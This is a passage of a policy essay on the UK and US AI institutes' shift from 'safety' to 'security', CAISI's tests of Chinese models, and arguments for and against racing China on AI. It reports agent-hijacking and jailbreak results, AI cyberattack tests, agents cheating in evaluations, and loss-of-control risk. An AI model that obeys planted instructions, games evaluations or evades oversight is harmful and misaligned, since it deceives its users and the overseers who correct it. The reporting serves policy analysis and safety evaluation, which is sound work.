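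The word "China" doesn't appear in the press release, the letter or the written statement. Kyle came closest to the race framing in the statement, where he wanted the "democratic world" to "maintain our leadership in AI". He also wrote that American companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, and that AISI would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". DeepSeek had released R1, an open Chinese model, the month before, and Kyle may well have had it in mind. But people can support testing a Chinese model for dangers whatever they think about racing. The British renaming is a clear case of the security framing, with at most a trace of the race framing.

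Kyle also continued to warn about loss of control, although every example in the press release involves a human wrongdoer. In both the letter and the statement, he cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". He wrote that nobody knew the full extent of those risks, but "we cannot afford to ignore them".

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, objected on the day of the announcement because it worried about insecure models being used in defence, not because it thought security would crowd out work on loss of control. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards using advanced AI in defence. She argued that these models have security flaws and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to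 train them. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would clear them for use before they were ready, and wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

Khlaaf read more into the defence partnership than the government had announced. Kyle described the joint work as assessing "dual-use scientific capabilities", meaning skills that could help a legitimate scientist or a weapons maker, which is different from approving AI for soldiers. Khlaaf's point about independence is stronger. In the same press release, the government quoted Amodei and announced an agreement on using AI in public services with Anthropic, whose models AISI evaluates. A separate government unit made that agreement, but the government was still promoting a company's products while testing them for danger.

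### The United States, November 2024 to June 2025

The US AI Safety Institute turned towards security before Donald Trump returned to office. In March 2024 its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described its aims as reducing the risks of AI models and watermarking content so people could tell synthetic material from real, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. That November the institute created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce.

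The institute chaired the taskforce. The other founding members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, came from these departments:

- Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems.
- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories.
- Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA.
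- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health.

They would build tests together and jointly assess risks involving nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The stated purpose was to "maintain American leadership in AI development" and to prevent adversaries from misusing American inventions. A reader could easily mistake this language for the Trump administration's.

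The institute announced the TRAINS taskforce on 20 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. The taskforce carried out a National Security Memorandum on AI that Biden had signed in October, so the election result can't explain the decision to move towards security, though it may have affected how the institute described the taskforce. TRAINS survived the change of government and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

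On 3 June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", rather than presenting CAISI as a turn towards security. He said innovators would no longer face such limits, though CAISI would still make sure that their systems met national security standards. Lutnick evidently thought that security language could serve as cover for regulation, which counts against the hope that adopting such language would be enough to win over the administration.

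Under its new remit, CAISI must concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control isn't on the list, and the word "demonstrable" probably makes it less likely to qualify, because it is easier to show that a model can help write malware than that a future one might escape its makers' control. CAISI must also compare American AI with "adversary" systems, track how widely other countries adopt foreign AI, and look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger can set off. Abroad, it must resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

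The remit plainly frames AI as a race, though it doesn't name China either. It includes assessing "the state of international AI competition" and pairs CAISI with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". MacKenzie has a good case on the testing, since CAISI stayed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), kept its voluntary agreements with companies, and still covered most of the hazards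 that TRAINS had covered. Carvao has a better case on the purpose of the testing, because an institute that had talked with allies about creating a level playing field for companies now had orders to secure dominance.

### Who made the decisions

Kyle told Parliament, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute". Lutnick acted "under the direction of President Trump". None of the official texts credits the institutes' own staff with the idea of renaming them.

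So the renamings are not evidence that safety-minded people changed their minds about China or anything else. Hogarth's endorsement adds little, because the chair of a government institute can hardly contradict a minister in the minister's own press release. TRAINS is slightly better evidence of the American staff's views, since their institute led it, though on presidential instructions.

The renamings show what the people in charge wanted to hear. From then on, pressure from above gave anyone at either institute who needed money or attention a reason to describe their work in the approved terms. Some may have done so as a tactic, and others may have come to see their work that way.

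### CAISI tests Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI published five such evaluations between September 2025 and July 2026.

| Published | Model tested | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | Behind on performance, cost, security and adoption |
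| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight capability benchmarks and a censorship test in four languages | Best Chinese model so far, but behind the American leaders |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind, but often cheaper than a comparable American model |
| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Tests of capability, safeguards and security | Level with an American model from December 2025, with mixed safeguards |
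| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Two cyberattack tests, run jointly with AISI | Well below the best American models |

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first of them. Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The largest gaps in ability were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

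The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

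A safety institute would want to run these tests whatever it was called, and a company thinking of building on DeepSeek would want to know the results. Some of the other comparisons are weaker. The claim about cost relied on a single American model that was 35% cheaper on average at a similar level of performance, but when CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 seven months later, it was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. That is useful to know, but testing for only one government's propaganda can't show which models are more politically biased overall.

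NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly at cyber tasks and mathematics. This understates CAISI's own results. The two models tied at 40% on one cyber benchmark, but Kimi scored 50.5% to DeepSeek's 36.7% on the other, and it beat every American model in the comparison on one of the two mathematics tests. In the censorship test, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

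The V4 evaluation was more careful. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from the statistics of school exams, in which each student has an ability and each question a difficulty. The model estimates both together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the chance that AI model i solves task j as

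pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θ is the AI model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so on any given task GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds. If V4 would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

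The comparison depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On one mathematics contest, V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 44%. DeepSeek had published results on tests where its model looked strong. CAISI had committed itself to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't choose them after seeing the results, and it gave each of the five fields equal weight. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. PortBench is not public, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But outsiders can't check the benchmark, and CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of it.

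A comparison with AISI's results gives no sign that CAISI exaggerated the American lead, even though CAISI has orders to secure American dominance. AISI, which has no such orders, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI put GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months before GLM-5.2. The comparison is a rough check and not fully independent, because the two bodies work together.

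By summer 2026 the tone had also changed. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but that it might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI also pointed out that users who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. This makes the 2025 jailbreak comparison a weaker guide to what a determined criminal could do with DeepSeek.

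The two renamed institutes did ordinary safety work together when they tested Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on 23 July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the first test, each model tried to write working attacks for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, an attack that lets the attacker run any code they like. The most capable models achieved it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

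The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A real company would be a harder target, because the test network had no defenders and had a deliberately planted route through it. Even so, the result gave people defending small, poorly protected networks a warning they could use before anyone could download the model.

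All five evaluations assess a Chinese model against American models. They measure many of the same things as earlier tests, but they are designed to show both whether a model is dangerous and who is ahead. Judging who is ahead became part of CAISI's job only with the new remit.

### Loss of control and testing before release

AISI kept working on loss of control after "security" replaced "safety" in its name. The OECD's entry on the institute lists research on deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its makers' aims while pursuing others. AISI also published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, a subject well outside Kyle's examples of weapons and crime. It still describes its goal as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial".

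In October 2026 the British government began to consider legislating on loss of control. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were also working out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which might unfold faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told companies they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

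The cybersecurity bill addresses the old safety concern. This fits the idea that safety work can continue under security language, but events probably helped. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that headlines by then were full of AI agents hacking governments. A minister could therefore see the problem however it was worded.

There is less sign of such work at CAISI, though it hasn't disappeared. Its research blog has a piece on AI agents cheating in evaluations, a kind of misbehavior that doesn't require an attacker. But CAISI's remit doesn't include research on how to keep advanced AI under control, so the researchers who do it can't cite an official mission when they want more money or staff.

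Both institutes depend on companies' cooperation to test models before release. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through such tests, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. CAISI's agreements with companies are also voluntary, as were its predecessor's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the United States, security agencies have taken over part of the safety institute's work. Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, presents advanced AI as a source of "new national security considerations". The NSA, CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which new models count as frontier models under a voluntary scheme for developers, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.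 An intelligence agency may well be better than a standards body at judging whether a model could break into a foreign network, but it is a worse place for research that outsiders need to read and criticise. Much of what people know about controlling AI comes from such research.

### A third name change

The two institutes also belonged to a network that dropped "safety" from its name. Nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". Britain became the network's coordinator.

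The network's new name refers to measurement, not to security or competition, and its work is technical. Members discussed how to automate evaluations and later published a list of good practices and open questions. But the two leading members describe the network differently. The AI Security Institute writes about building trust and shared ways to understand AI systems. NIST links CAISI's international work to promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering "authoritarian influence". The members may have chosen the word "measurement" because both institutes can support measuring AI systems without agreeing on the purpose. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer judge the network against a purpose stated in its name, as they could when the name included "safety".

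### Where the two institutes stood in late 2026

The American body, CAISI, changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The remit on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

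ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes the centre as a tiny division that had lost staff. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

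The centre was still working. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the military contractor Scale AI released a test of chemistry risks developed through a partnership with the centre, though the company published it rather than the centre.

Control was also moving from the Commerce Department to the White House. The administration planned to transfer three senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had already been asked to report informally to a White House office.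 Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

The American centre has a longer list of duties than Britain's AISI, including tracking worldwide competition in AI, but a much smaller budget. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI gets, although the United States has by far the larger AI industry. OpenAI, whose models the centre evaluates, has asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. Neither renaming announcement set a new budget, so the change of name doesn't explain the gap.

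AISI has been more stable. Jade Leung, who helped set it up and was its chief technology officer, became its vice-chair in September 2026 after leaving her full-time posts for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with building up its technical research. At the end of November, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the institute highly effective and note that it attracts leading technical staff despite paying less than industry.

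In October, AISI was evaluating the newest generation of models after working with developers and the American government. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access to the models, which depends on the developers' goodwill, has been under threat.

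## The case that a US lead buys time for safety

The most charitable explanation for why safety-minded people came to favour an American lead is that they heard a good argument for it and accepted it. The best-known version of that argument comes from Amodei, who thinks American companies can slow down for safety only if China is well behind them. The institutes' new names don't explain the change in these people's views, because ministers made the decision to rename them.

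### Amodei's argument, step by step

Amodei set out the argument in his February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. It has four steps:

1. Powerful AI is worth so much, economically and militarily, that two evenly matched countries will both keep pushing it forward unless they see very strong evidence of danger.
2. Neither country can then afford safety rules. Opponents of American AI bills had said that if the United States slowed itself down, China would jump ahead. Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct".
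3. A country with a lead has time to spare. If the United States is two years ahead, it can spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front.
4. Export controls widen the gap without using up that time, as speeding up would.

Suppose, for example, that American developers would reach a dangerous level of capability in January 2027 and Chinese developers in January 2029. If the Americans spend six months on safety work, they reach that level in July 2027 and still lead by 18 months. If export controls delay the Chinese developers by a year, the Americans can spend 18 months on safety work instead of six and keep the same lead.

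No single company can use the country's spare time alone, though. If Anthropic stopped for six months, its American competitors would pass it. Amodei answers that one law can bind all of them, and that even the threat of a law gives careless companies a reason to behave. So the third step requires American legislation, or at least an agreement between companies, as well as a lead over China.

Amodei thought smugglers would always get a few tens of thousands of chips past export controls and into China, but that a million chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, would be much harder to hide. He also accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. That didn't worry him much, because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. The argument therefore depends on his forecast. If powerful AI arrives in 2040, the controls will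 have given China a reason to build its own chip industry without giving the US extra time for safety when it is needed.

He admitted that the plan "may be futile". But someone who has always feared a race can support it because of that fear, as a reasoned change of strategy. Anyone who supports it for this reason should also want the United States to use its lead to work on safety.

### *The Adolescence of Technology*

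A year later, Amodei (2026) gave the dangers much more space in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the essay's forecast that, if progress continues, AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years.

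Amodei asks readers to imagine powerful AI as a country of 50 million people that appears around 2027, all of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. He worries about what such a country might want, whether terrorists could use it, and whether a dictator or a company could take over the world with it. He thinks a mixture of intelligence, agency, coherence and "poor controllability" is plausible and calls it "a recipe for existential danger", though he denies that powerful AI will inevitably turn on people. The blogger Zvi quotes these passages at length in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

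As in 2025, Amodei expects others to go ahead if one developer stops, and he wants strict export controls to give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. Zvi agrees with him about the controls but doubts that describing the situation so adversarially will lead to good outcomes, and he reads Amodei's essay as a renewed commitment to racing.

### Why a rival's win could be a catastrophe in itself

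A second argument for an American lead is that it could keep a dictatorship from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which would matter even if none of the lead were used for safety. Dictators have usually had to fear foreign enemies, and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with that advantage would have no foreign enemies left to fear, and if its weapons were autonomous, it wouldn't need the soldiers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might produce an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and such a regime could last as long as humanity does.

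Amodei names four tools that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. They include swarms of fully autonomous weapons, AI mass surveillance, and propaganda that works on each person individually for years.

The obvious objection is that an American government could use the same tools. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to overpower China's army could also overpower everyone else in the United States, which would make a coup much easier for whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency. They add that a government in a race would have to build the system quickly and in secret, leaving little room for oversight. Amodei answers that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic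 adversaries". That rule is sensible, but someone would have to enforce it against the people who control an AI powerful enough to defeat an army.

The objection weakens the argument without defeating it. The argument requires only that an American win be better than a Chinese one, even if it isn't good. The smaller someone thinks that difference is, the less risk it can justify.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

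The idea that a lead leaves room for caution is older than the argument about China. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled it as a mathematical game. The paper's acknowledgements thank Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later became one of the main critics of race rhetoric.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

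A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can, but if it is too careful, the second team will cut corners and overtake it. To overtake, the second team must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff if it wins. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). Staying behind is the better choice as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which works out as s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

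s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. A lead of 0.5 brings the chance down to 50%.

This formula matches Amodei's argument, since the leader can be exactly as careful as its lead allows. But the leader's safety also depends on enmity. At a lead of 0.1, halving enmity doubles the leader's safety, just as doubling the lead would. A policy that doubled both America's lead and its enmity with China would therefore leave the leader's safety unchanged.

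Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know less. If no team knows any capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the one case in n that it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. These balance at s = μ/(en). Putting numbers into the formulas for two teams gives the following chances of disaster:

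| μ | e | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A higher μ lowers the risk because skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With μ = 2 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60% when no team knows its own or its rivals' capability.

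In this model, surprisingly, it is never more dangerous for teams not to know how far apart they are than to know. A team that knows it is just behind also knows that it could take the lead by cutting safety a little. Both sides can learn the size of the gap from test results like CAISI's. In the model, that knowledge makes a wide gap safer and a narrow one more dangerous.

The model supports only part of the case for a lead. Chance sets each team's capability, so teams can't choose to pull ahead, and the model can't show whether trying to is wise. The leader also uses its whole lead for safety because it has no other use for it, whereas real governments do. In the formula, a bigger lead and less enmity have the same effect, but Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

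### A worked example

Whether to race can be reduced to three numbers. Racing lowers the chance that the rival wins by r, and raises the chance of loss of control by m. A rival's win is d times as bad as loss of control. Racing then pays if

r × d > m

Suppose that racing makes a rival's win 20 percentage points less likely and loss of control 5 points more likely, so r = 0.20 and m = 0.05. The break-even value of d is 0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25. Someone should therefore race if they think a rival's win is more than a quarter as bad as loss of control, and not otherwise.

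So two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about racing. d may be quite low if loss of control means that everyone dies, because people living under a dictatorship can at least hope to outlast it, but it may be close to 1 if the dictatorship would be worldwide and permanent. The physicist Arthur Compton took the first view when faced with the risk that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, saying it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

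Katzke and Futerman, who quote Compton, give a similar example. American leaders believe there is a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think the two outcomes are equally bad, they will build it. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show how a state that puts its own survival first could choose to risk everyone's. They don't recommend that choice.

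The formula leaves out at least three things: war, the rival's response, and whether anyone uses the lead to work on safety. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each could matter.

| Assumption | r | m | Break-even d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| The leader certainly spends its lead on safety | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| The leader never does | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
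| Racing also makes war 5 points likelier, and war is half as bad as loss of control | 0.20 | 0.05, plus 0.025 for war | 0.38 |
| The rival responds by racing harder | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

Amodei could reply that export controls barely raise m, since they don't make American developers go faster. If the United States spent the extra time on safety, m could even be negative, and the policy would be worthwhile even if a Chinese win did little harm. This is the best argument for his position, but it supports holding China back, not speeding up American development. It also depends on how China responds and on what Washington does with the time.

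### Whether anyone can control the winner's AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied to Amodei's 2024 essay in the month it appeared and called its strategy the "entente delusion". He argued that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever finishes first loses along with everyone else. In his view, m in the formula is so large that no plausible d makes racing worthwhile. He thought the United States and China should each, out of self-interest, restrain their own developers and build AI tools that people can control instead of AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

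Amodei in effect replies that this may be true and still not help. In 2025 he thought the evidence of danger was too weak to make two superpowers stop, and a country that stops alone may only change whose AI escapes. But he also said that truly compelling evidence might change the situation, so stronger evidence would weaken his reply. In a later policy essay, he wrote that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind" the cyber risks of Anthropic's Mythos models.

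Katzke and Futerman argue against racing by starting from its advocates' own assumption that AI will bring a decisive advantage. Such an advantage requires very fast improvement, which is also when an AI is hardest to control, because methods that worked on last month's system may fail on this month's. An advocate could correctly answer that buying time doesn't require a decisive advantage, but without one a rival's win is much less terrible. Assuming a decisive advantage therefore makes both d and m high, so an advocate can't choose the two numbers separately.

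People also dispute whether slower development would help safety research at all. Researchers need advanced models to study, and they increasingly use AI in that work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, grant this but point out that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose most of their value if competition keeps developers from stopping when a model fails. And faster AI development doesn't speed up legislation or treaties very much. Amodei himself worries that early government measures are at least a year behind AI's progress. If so, a six-month pause would be too short for the law to catch up.

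### How the rival reacts

A large lead might also provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that if Chinese spies can steal American models, China will keep pace. If they can't, China may decide to attack the American project before it succeeds. China might hold off because it thinks it can still win, but only in a very close race, which would leave no time to spare for safety. It might also hold off because its leaders don't believe in superintelligence, but then the United States has much less reason to race.

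Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start such a war, but they think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. That is also when a lead would be most valuable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the rival's response at the centre of their case. They start from the payoffs that an advocate of racing might use, and then revise them. The numbers are what a country gets from each choice:

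| Own choice | Advocate's view: rival holds back | Advocate's view: rival races | Revised: rival holds back | Revised: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because of risks such as war, misuse, misaligned AI and a gradual handover of power to machines. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a small lead may not be decisive. If AI improves in steps, a country might need to be at step 30 while its rival is at step 15 to have a decisive lead, and theft could close that gap overnight. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, while stopping the most capable governments takes level 5.

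Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on the revised numbers a country with no influence over its rival should still race. Racing scores the same as holding back if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on the further claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but if these are taken at face value, holding back is the better choice if it cuts the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%.

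The security dilemma makes the claim plausible, and a government that holds back can still offer agreements or make threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no country is certain to race whatever happens, so they take no position on how to respond to a rival that is. Amodei told ChinaTalk that by default the US and China would "race to build it as fast as they can". Much of the disagreement between them and Amodei is therefore about China, which can't be settled with a payoff table.

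### Whether anyone spends the lead on safety

In 2024 Aschenbrenner made a promise like Amodei's, writing that the United States could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead to get safety right, for example by doing extra alignment work while AI was improving fastest. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed Washington would want to do this. They find that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to dominate AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Officials who built up the lead out of fear of China may be the least willing to give any of it up, because in a race each month spent on safety looks like a month given to China.

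The writer Scott Alexander thinks safety rules would take away little of a US lead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimates that testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train the next generation of models. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the cost of the safety bills then under discussion nearer to 1%. He allows another 1% for outside audits and checks on where chips are. With 2% added to its costs, a United States that could otherwise train a model ten times as big as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as big.

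Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years. At that rate, a 2% cost would shorten the US lead by roughly three to six days. This is a good answer to the claim that testing and disclosure rules would hand victory to China, but it doesn't show that the United States can spare six months, a quarter of Amodei's hypothetical lead. It also weakens Amodei's second step, because if useful safety rules take up less than a week, even a country with a narrow lead can adopt them. The lead matters for slower safety measures, such as delaying a model until researchers understand it.

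Alexander also thinks that some safety rules could lengthen the lead. Rules that make companies protect their models from theft would keep out Chinese spies, and tracking where chips go would make smuggling harder. He finds it odd that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules want to sell China advanced chips. He cites projections that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If sales of advanced chips were allowed, it would add only about twice as much. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has since repeatedly loosened its controls and let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

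The American government has therefore given up some of the lead for trade, while the clearest recent case of anyone using it for safety came from a company, Anthropic, which delayed training in late 2026. This doesn't refute Amodei, who has argued for tighter controls throughout, but it does mean that people who supported a lead in order to buy time were relying on a government that also wanted to use it for other purposes.

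### Deterrence instead of a lead

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that AI could bring dominance, but they would rather stop anyone from getting a decisive lead than help the United States get one. They call the threat to sabotage any bid for such a lead mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

They describe a series of escalating responses. Spies first find out what the project is doing. Saboteurs then tamper with training so that the model performs poorly, much as the Stuxnet virus covertly damaged Iran's nuclear programme. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missiles, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think a country in the lead could protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. One deep underground would take three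 to five times as long to build, and spies and hackers could still get in.

"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects an American Manhattan Project for AI. It argues that satellites would easily spot the project and that a large share of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. It also argues that a country that let AI systems do AI research at full speed without people would very probably lose control of them. Yet fear of losing the race could lead officials to accept a risk of 10% or more, whereas the physicist Arthur Compton's limit for the first atomic test was three in a million.

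Deterrence would also buy time for safety, but for both sides. While neither country dared to go further, they could agree on inspections and work out which projects were harmless.

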